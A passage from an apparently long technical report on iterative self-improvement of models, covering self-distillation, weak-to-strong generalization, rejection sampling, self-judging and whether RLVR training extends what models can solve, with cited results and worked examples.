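The second round still helps, because it removes more noise than signal. By the third, little noise remains, so the loop mostly removes signal. If the loop continues forever, the prediction goes to zero.

The factors stay fixed only if the penalty does. Mobahi and colleagues analyse a version in which each round sets the penalty so that the fit misses its labels by a fixed amount. The penalty then tends to grow as the labels shrink, and the prediction reaches exactly zero after a finite number of rounds. They also prove that any number of rounds is equivalent to a single fit with a different kernel (the function that determines which patterns are easy to fit), so although the loop improves the fit, one well-chosen fit could do the same.

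Neural networks behave similarly, although the proof doesn't cover them directly. When the researchers ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on standard image classifiers, accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined.

### Generations of image classifiers

Furlanello and colleagues had already tried a few generations of distillation in 2018. Each new network started from random weights and learned to match the previous one's outputs. The table shows the percentage test error of three networks on the task with 100 categories.

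| Network | Original | 1st student | 2nd student | 3rd student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |

Furlanello and colleagues say the improvements are inconsistent and saturate after a few generations. The results in the table are too noisy to give a reliable gain ratio. For the first network, two students of the same original teacher, trained with different random seeds, had errors of 17.61 and 16.95 per cent, a difference as large as a typical generation's gain. The loop received only new random starting weights and the compute for another training run, with no new images or labels.

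Noisy Student, a method from Google, produced larger gains but also used much larger outside inputs. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then used the teacher to label images from a pool of 300 million, setting aside the existing labels. They trained a larger student model on both sets and used it as the next teacher.

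The larger network scored 85.5 per cent when trained on the labelled images alone, then 87.6, 88.1 and 88.4 per cent over three rounds of the loop. The gains were 2.1, 0.5 and 0.3 points. The second round kept the first round's settings, and its gain ratio was about 0.24 (0.5 divided by 2.1). In the third round, the researchers doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each training step.

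The method is named after the noise that the researchers added to the student's training by randomly distorting its images and disabling parts of its network. The teacher labelled clean images, and the student had to give the same labels despite the noise. Without noise, a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have nothing left to learn from the unlabelled images. In a one-round test on a smaller network, the full method raised accuracy from 84.0 to 85.1 per cent, while a version without noise on the unlabelled images reached only 84.3. The distortions are an outside input too, since people chose them knowing that a shifted or darkened photo of a cat still shows a cat.

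### Language models that teach themselves

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that if a language model trains on its own unselected answers, the average update is zero. The weights can still drift randomly, as the frequency of the obscure village did in the previous section.

Even so, accuracy can rise in practice. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model through five rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks and trained on all of them, right or wrong. On 500 other tasks, pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 41.5 per cent, but pass@64 fell from 72.0 to 70.4 per cent, a difference of eight tasks. The average number of structurally different correct programs among 64 attempts at a task also fell, from 12.8 to 8.5.

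This looks like amplification with some loss of variety. The proof assumes exact samples from the model, but common sampling settings leave out unlikely tokens. Training on such samples can strengthen a model's preference for its most common outputs. That may explain the higher pass@1, but the experiment was a single training run. Long and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses 50 fixed reference solutions to adjust the model while it generates text. With the remedy, the model kept 90 per cent of its original variety, compared with 66 per cent without it, and pass@64 ended at 72.6 per cent, barely above where it began.

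Most self-distillation methods for language models give the teacher copy information that the student lacks. In *UniSD* (2026), for example, the teacher is given the correct answer or a worked demonstration, while the student gets only the question. The student attempts the problem, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The two copies can have the same weights, but the answer is an outside input.

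A teacher that has seen the answer can also be a bad example for a student that hasn't, because it has little reason to express uncertainty or try another approach. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that students learned to express less uncertainty and gave shorter answers. Their performance in mathematical reasoning fell by up to 40 per cent. The harm was on unfamiliar problems, where expressing uncertainty is useful.

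Repetition can also make the teacher worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) reports that two existing methods for training AI agents deteriorated over successive cycles. The teacher succeeded less often even when the tasks and the extra information it received stayed the same. After three cycles, a modified method that trains on selected steps had success rates averaging 22.5 percentage points higher than those of the original methods.

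The most encouraging result comes from *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), in which a model learns to revise its own answers using a signal that indicates only whether an answer is correct. The revising model then teaches a copy to answer well at the first attempt. Progress levelled off while the teacher stayed fixed, but resumed when the improved student replaced it. The student was about as good at revising as its teacher (it gained 5.3 per cent from revision, against the teacher's 5.0), so it kept the ability that the loop depends on, though the loop still needed an external correctness signal.

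A longer experiment suggests that such gains can run out within a few rounds. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports four rounds with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that produced new attempts for each round. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by less each time, from 55.5 per cent to 58.6, 61.2 and 62.1, then fell to 61.0 in the fourth round. Each round used roughly the same amount of resources.

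### A weaker teacher

If students could reliably outperform their teachers, a chain of them might keep improving. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested one step of such a chain at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

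(student − weak teacher)/(student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the comparison model 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied by task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

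Burns and colleagues attribute the success to knowledge the larger model already had from pretraining. The weak labels show which task to do, and the student does it with its own abilities. A student that fits the labels too closely starts to copy the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited data it should in principle copy them perfectly. Adding a training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent where the gap between teacher and student was widest. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

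The OpenAI researchers also tried a chain in which each student labelled data for a slightly larger one. In chess, three small steps worked better than one big step. The smaller steps helped only slightly on language tasks in early tests, and not at all in predicting preferences. Each step used a larger pretrained model, so even the chess chain needed increasing input from outside the loop.

Later work recovered far more of the gap, but only in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with 0.5 billion. On a test of chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for the best method that two researchers had tuned by hand. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so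 correct labels guided the search even though the student never trained on them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it added only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's existing knowledge, and they suspect that it worked poorly. Even a perfect score on this measure would mean only that the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

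### A teacher with extra computation

A model can also become its own stronger teacher by spending more computation on each answer. This is the idea behind iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes one version. The current model answers several easier questions, a user combines its answers into an answer to a harder question, and the next model learns to give that answer directly. The new model then helps with still harder questions. (In this scheme, "amplification" means adding computation, not making a model more reliable at what it can already do.)

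The improvement comes from the extra computation, and distillation trains the student to reproduce it with less computation. The loop therefore compounds only if the same extra computation still helps after the student has learned the last round's improvement.

Repeatedly distilling a model's majority vote soon stops helping. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts is correct about 98 per cent of the time. A student that learns to give the majority answer can gain only about two more percentage points from further voting. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same procedure produces a student that is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

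Breaking a problem into parts can keep helping for more rounds. Suppose a model can follow a chain of four cross-references in a table. Two calls in a row can follow eight, and if the next model learns to follow all eight in one call, two of its calls can follow sixteen. After five rounds, a single call can follow 128. In this ideal case the loop compounds, because the length of the chain doubles every round while each round still uses only two calls.

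The size of the student limits repeated distillation, because a fixed network can do only so much calculation in a single call. Errors also accumulate. If the original model gets each four-step piece right 99 per cent of the time and the students copy its mistakes, a 128-step answer depends on 32 such pieces and is right only about 72 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks like this, where problems divide cleanly into parts. Many real problems don't divide so cleanly, so someone has to find a useful division and notice when a part is wrong. AlphaZero, a program that distils a search over possible moves into a neural network, avoids much of this difficulty because the rules of the game determine who has won.

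## Training on a model's own checked answers

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each question and developers train only on the answers a verifier accepts, as in the algebra loop from the first section. They then repeat the process with the new model.

Two early versions are STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023), which *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. Both need questions with known final answers, but not worked solutions. STaR generates one solution per question, choosing the most probable token at each step, and keeps it if the final answer is right. ReST-EM samples several solutions per question and keeps every correct one. To limit overfitting, both methods start each round of training from the base model instead of the latest version.

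### What the verifier adds

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time. Training it on all its answers would leave that figure unchanged on average. If it trains only on the correct answers and copies them perfectly, it will always answer that question correctly. The information about which answers to keep comes from the verifier.

An imperfect verifier can help too. If it accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, then from 40 right and 60 wrong answers it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57 per cent of the training data is right. Each round doubles the odds of a right answer, because the verifier is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Two more rounds would raise accuracy to 73 and then 84 per cent, provided the verifier judged the new model's answers equally well.

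Even an answer key is an imperfect check, because it tests the final answer and not the reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and the loop then trains the model on whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

### Why easy questions dominate

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 8 attempts, a problem the model solves 30 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of entering the training set, while one it solves 1 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance. If developers keep every correct solution, the imbalance is larger, with an average of 2.4 solutions to the easier problem and 0.08 to the harder one. Making 64 attempts raises the harder problem's chance to 47 per cent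 but takes eight times as much compute.

Zhong and colleagues saw this imbalance on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, attempted each of about 8,300 questions ten times. It failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of them, and smaller models failed on more questions.

Their remedy, HSIR, searches failed solutions for a step where the model reaches the right answer before switching to a wrong one. It cuts the reasoning off there and has the model answer immediately. Nearly 70 per cent of the questions with no correct solution had at least one such step, though with so few options some of these were probably lucky guesses too. HSIR also discards repetitive solutions.

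### The gap between judging and answering

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers may ask the model to judge its own answers. This can work if judging is easier than answering, as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage with the generation-verification gap:

accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers.

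In the example with the imperfect verifier, the gap is about 17.1 points. The *relative* gap divides by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives 29 per cent. (Song and colleagues calculate this for each question and then average.)

They measured the gap in several families of open models, using 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. With suitable judging prompts, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger answerer, because the stronger answerer's mistakes were harder to spot.

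The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point at every size, presumably because checking an answer requires the same fact as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, while about 26 per cent of the answers that passed its own check were right.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's gain came from learning the answer format that the test required rather than from better mathematics, which is why the two smaller models improved by more than the gap allowed.

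### Sharpening

Self-judged training can't create information that the model lacks, so Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it makes existing knowledge easier to reach. They call this *sharpening*, which means shifting the model's probability towards the answers it scores highest.

Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. This is easy to calculate for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be very hard. Suppose a model starts 60 per cent of its answers with the word A and then splits evenly between two endings. The other 40 per cent start with B and all end the same way. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 30 per cent and misses the answer starting with B, which has a probability of 40 per cent.

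A model is sharpened if, on nearly all questions, it gives nearly all its probability to its top-scoring answer. *Coverage* is the average of 1/*p* across questions, where *p* is the base model's probability of giving that answer. If *p* is 5 per cent on every question, coverage is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores the base model's answers needs a number of samples proportional to coverage to sharpen the model. Training on the best-scoring of many samples comes close to this limit. Methods that explore unusual answers can need fewer samples.

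Sharpening has a ceiling because the base model fixes the target. One version of the update squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If three possible answers start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the leading answer rises to 66, 87 and 98 per cent over three rounds. This makes the model much more reliable if the leading answer is correct, but if the correct answer started at 30 per cent, accuracy falls to 24, 11 and 2 per cent.

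The method works only where a model's most probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that this was often true. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often gave better results than choosing the most probable word at each step, and training preserved some of this benefit. In this report's terms, this is amplification. Researchers disagree about whether training with an outside verifier can go further.

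### More accepted answers, up to a point

With an outside verifier, the loop has a genuine source of feedback, since a better model gets more answers accepted and so has more data to train on. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, turn this into a formula. If the current accuracy is *x*, then with high probability the next model's accuracy is at least about

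1 − γ − *k*/√*x*.

γ is a small share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and *k* is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions per round. The full formula includes a small correction for chance. With γ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy changes as follows:

| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
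| 5% | 0.6% | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 20% | 45% | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| 85% | 68% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

For a model that starts at 20 per cent, the feedback works well at first. But the number of accepted answers can't exceed the number of questions, so the extra data runs out and the guarantee levels off at about 65 per cent. Using four times as many questions per round would halve *k* and raise that ceiling to about 79 per cent. A model that starts too low gets too few accepted answers to learn from, while one that starts above the ceiling has no guarantee of improving.

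These are minimum guarantees, and a real model could do better. Still, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a large set of problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
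| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

Three of the six models gained more in the second round than in the first, so their gain ratios were above 1. All three ratios fell well below 1 in the next round. The model that started near 98 per cent got worse.

The result also depended on the number of questions. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 27.5 to 30.7 per cent over three rounds with 2,400 questions per round, but fell to 23.5 per cent with 600. Allowing up to 16 attempts at each of the 2,400 questions raised the final score to 32.9 per cent.

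### Starting with easy questions

A curriculum that moves from easy to hard questions uses the same feedback. Easy questions produce many accepted answers, and the improved model then gets more answers accepted on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues proved that the curriculum has a better guarantee than using the same mixture of questions in every round, provided that the model starts out accurate enough, each round has enough questions, and difficulty rises in moderate steps. The order hardly matters if the steps are too small, and the model finds too few correct answers at the next level if they are too large.

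In experiments on ten types of mathematics problem, the best curriculum for nine types mixed some questions of every difficulty into each round. The largest benefit over a fixed mixture was 17 points, on sums with many terms. A strict progression from easy to hard did worse than the fixed mixture on four of the ten types. The researchers also left out types on which the curriculum made little difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than in these experiments.

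### Scores over successive rounds

Zhong and colleagues ran three rounds of STaR, ReST-EM and HSIR on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table shows average accuracy on MedQA and GSM8K, in per cent. All the models had first been trained on 1,000 worked solutions per task from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the loop began with some distillation.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
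|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

ReST-EM gained 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points in its three rounds, so each gain was about 0.4 times the one before. If that ratio held, all further rounds together would add about half a point. The training set grew by 14 per cent in the second round and 5 per cent in the third, which shows that the feedback from accepted answers was present but weakening.

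A longer test suggests that even the half point is optimistic. Over five rounds with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MedQA, STaR and ReST-EM both improved at first and then declined. Zhong and colleagues suspect overfitting to easy questions. HSIR, which collects more solutions to hard questions, kept improving, but by less each round, which they take as a sign of an upper limit. The test covered one small model on one task, so it gives little evidence about when larger models would peak.

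The loop can also damage skills it doesn't train. IRPO, a related method, trains a model to prefer its correct solutions over its incorrect ones. After one round on GSM8K, the 7B model scored 52.6 per cent on the medical questions, but after three rounds it scored 41.3 per cent. With HSIR's version of the same training, the score stayed at about 53.5 per cent.

### When the model is its own judge

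The simplest replacement for an answer key is a majority vote among the model's own answers. In one round of ReST-EM, Zhong and colleagues found that this cost surprisingly little, with an average accuracy of 66.3 per cent instead of 67.2. But voting needs short answers that are easy to compare. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades, so the method can also cover open-ended tasks. (Some later systems write their own questions as well.)

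*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests how close this method comes to training with true labels. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right or wrong only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. The models then trained to prefer the answers judged right. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

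In another version, the judge explained what was wrong and the model revised its answer, up to four times. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

| Gemma 3 model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With revision, the 12B model achieved 87 per cent of the gain that true labels gave, while the 1B model did not improve. The middle column slightly overstates the method's benefit because it shows the best of four settings for how strongly the verdicts had to agree. At the other three settings, the 1B model got worse.

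Size doesn't fully explain the results, because Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than the smaller Gemma 4B. Training on its own verdicts raised its score from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent, while training on true labels raised it to 30.6 per cent. The models also gained little from training on a broader set of reasoning questions, many of which had no answer that a program could check. Gemma 4B improved by 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another after training on that set.

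Repeating the loop helped less each time. Gemma 4B's score on the puzzles rose from 31.0 per cent to 40.7, 43.3 and then 44.1, so each gain was about 0.3 times the previous one. The last gain was within the noise, and three of the four settings tried in that round lowered the score. The share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent, so this too looks like amplification.

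### How the judge's mistakes get into the model

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the model learns to repeat it. A judge can also reject a right answer, which wastes a good example and does the most harm on hard questions, where right answers are rare.

Qi and colleagues counted how many of 50 right and 50 wrong answers each model accepted. Gemma 4B accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, so the odds that an answer was right rose by a factor of only about 1.2 when the model accepted it. The 1B model accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones. This is barely better than chance and probably explains why it learned so little.

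Asking for more verdicts removes random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If a model always finds a certain faulty argument convincing, it will approve that argument every time, even when asked for 16 verdicts. Training then makes the argument more common, and nothing inside the loop can reveal the mistake. Song and colleagues saw signs of this over repeated rounds. Single attempts became more accurate, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell. They suggest the judge was rejecting rare correct answers and the model was settling on wrong ones.

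Revision has a similar weakness. In 100 test cases, one revision by Gemma 4B corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 12 right ones. The 1B model corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

Training can also improve the judge. After one round, Gemma 4B accepted 31 of the 50 right answers and only 9 of the wrong ones. By the simple odds calculation, the next round should have gained more than the first, but it gained 2.6 points instead of 9.7, probably because the wrong answers left after filtering are mostly ones the judge tends to accept. When Qi and colleagues used true labels for the second round, accuracy rose from 40.7 to 53.2 per cent.

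## Whether checked training extends what a model can solve

Checked training makes models more reliable, and it may also let them solve problems the base model couldn't. If it only improves reliability, the gains must end once the model reliably solves everything the base model could sometimes solve.

The usual score, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt, and it doesn't distinguish how many problems a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. A pass@1 of 30 per cent could mean that the model solves every problem 30 per cent of the time, or that it always solves 30 per cent of the problems and never the rest. Pass@k instead averages the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt. With a large *k*, it estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

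Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems half the time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve 40 per cent of the problems. Researchers use the term "crossover" for the point where the base model overtakes it.

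### The crossover in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely. Rejection sampling is similar but learns only from the successes.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased towards a maximum that was typically between 128 and 1,024. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

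They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single training run. The table shows its percentage scores on 821 mathematics problems not used for training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gains at one attempt shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0 and then 1.2, while the losses at 256 attempts grew from 0.8 points to 1.7 and then 2.7.

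The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of those 20. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models find known solutions more efficiently but adds no new reasoning. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.

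### Much longer training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged that conclusion with ProRL, which trains for thousands of steps instead of hundreds. ProRL uses a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and limits how far the model can drift from a reference copy, which it resets periodically. They reported that a 1.5B model trained this way beat its base model across the whole range of *k* and solved some problems the base model had never solved.

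Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of ProRL's developers, retested ProRL in *The Invisible Leash?* with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Across 3,404 questions, the first version of ProRL solved 36 that the base model had missed, but missed 163 that the base model had solved. For a later version, the corresponding counts were 48 and 175.

Of those 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring a network of 20 points, ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another colouring task, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt, against the base model's 4 per cent, but with 1,024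 attempts it scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

### Testing whether the crossing is real

These comparisons often depend on a gap of one or two points, which could be noise. Neighbouring values on a pass@k curve also come from the same attempts, so they tend to be wrong together. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) therefore required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue's team had used, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one narrowly met the standard, and none did after a correction for running many tests.

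The length limit matters because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 per cent of its attempts and its trained version in 12 per cent, and the two models' curves did not cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed, and the crossing met the standard.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with the longer limit, giving each model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 new competition problems. ProRL's 1.5B model beat its base model by 11.4 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128. Another 1.5B model showed a similar crossover, but two 7B models showed no clear loss.

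A trained model's deficit against its base does not always disappear with more attempts. Yang trained four versions of another 1.5B model with reinforcement learning, and all of them fell behind their base at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they were still 10 to 17 problems behind out of 3,000, although only one of the four cases of the base overtaking a trained version met the full standard. A version trained on reference solutions, which bring in outside information, was 24 problems ahead of the base.

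### Why some problems drop out

In the cleaner test, ProRL never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it solved about 11 that the base had not. It solved most other hard problems more often than the base did. The base solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems that only the base had solved, ProRL usually converged on a single wrong answer. When Yang gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, it got the right answer in only 17 per cent of attempts.

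*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains mathematically how a gain can come with this kind of loss. Suppose algebra solves 60 per cent of problems, geometry solves the other 40 per cent, and a model picks one of the two at random on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 50 per cent and its pass@2 is 75 per cent. If training makes it pick algebra 80 per cent of the time, pass@1 rises to 56 per cent but pass@2 falls to 72 per cent.

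Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. A crossover is certain only under a further assumption, which ensures that the loss reaches the hardest problems. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out that training creates a new one. In arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

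### Training that does reach new problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training usually makes only about eight attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it keeps making the model's answers less varied.

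A 7B model trained in the standard way learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. With no correct answers to reinforce, the update only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

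*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of training that extends what a model can solve. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4B model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt was unsuccessful and so earned the same reward. The researchers then added an outside input that the ordinary loop lacked, partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

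A model can also start solving new problems just by becoming more reliable at each step. If a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 13. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this effect to explain how practice on problems a model can solve can help it solve ones it couldn't before. The model then seems to have gained a new ability, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

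### What counts as being able to solve a problem

No number of failed attempts can show that a model's chance of success is exactly zero. After 128 attempts without a success, a success rate as high as 2.3 per cent is still consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 16,384 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.02 per cent. A solution therefore counts as "new" only relative to the number of attempts that failed to find it.

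Raising *k* indefinitely doesn't help either. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts and unrestricted sampling, any model would eventually solve every problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes instead measuring the share of problems that a model solves at or above some minimum rate. In the first example of this section, if the minimum is 1 per cent, the base model's share is 100 per cent and the trained model's is 60 per cent. If the minimum is 20 per cent, the trained model's share is still 60 per cent, but the base model's falls to 0. Because the minimum affects which model scores higher, it has to depend on what the model is for.

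Lucky guesses are a more practical problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved. On primary-school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also saw crossovers in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution must pass a set of tests. Yang, however, found no statistically supported crossover on two programming benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

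The hand checks covered few problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a 32B base model frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes counting a right answer only if another model also judges the reasoning correct. This filters out some guesses but introduces the judge's mistakes.

Whether a solution found once in 4,000 attempts counts as ability depends partly on whether anyone can recognise it. A proof checker can identify the correct solution, so the attempts may be worth the computation. Without a verifier, the user can't tell which of the 4,000 answers is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts are most valuable on rarely solved problems, so a model that loses the ability to solve them becomes less useful for search even if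 its first answers improve.

A training loop makes far fewer attempts at each problem than these tests do. If it makes 16, it has a 0.4 per cent chance of finding a solution that appears once in 4,000 attempts, so it will almost never learn from such a solution.

### A loop with an exact checker and no teacher

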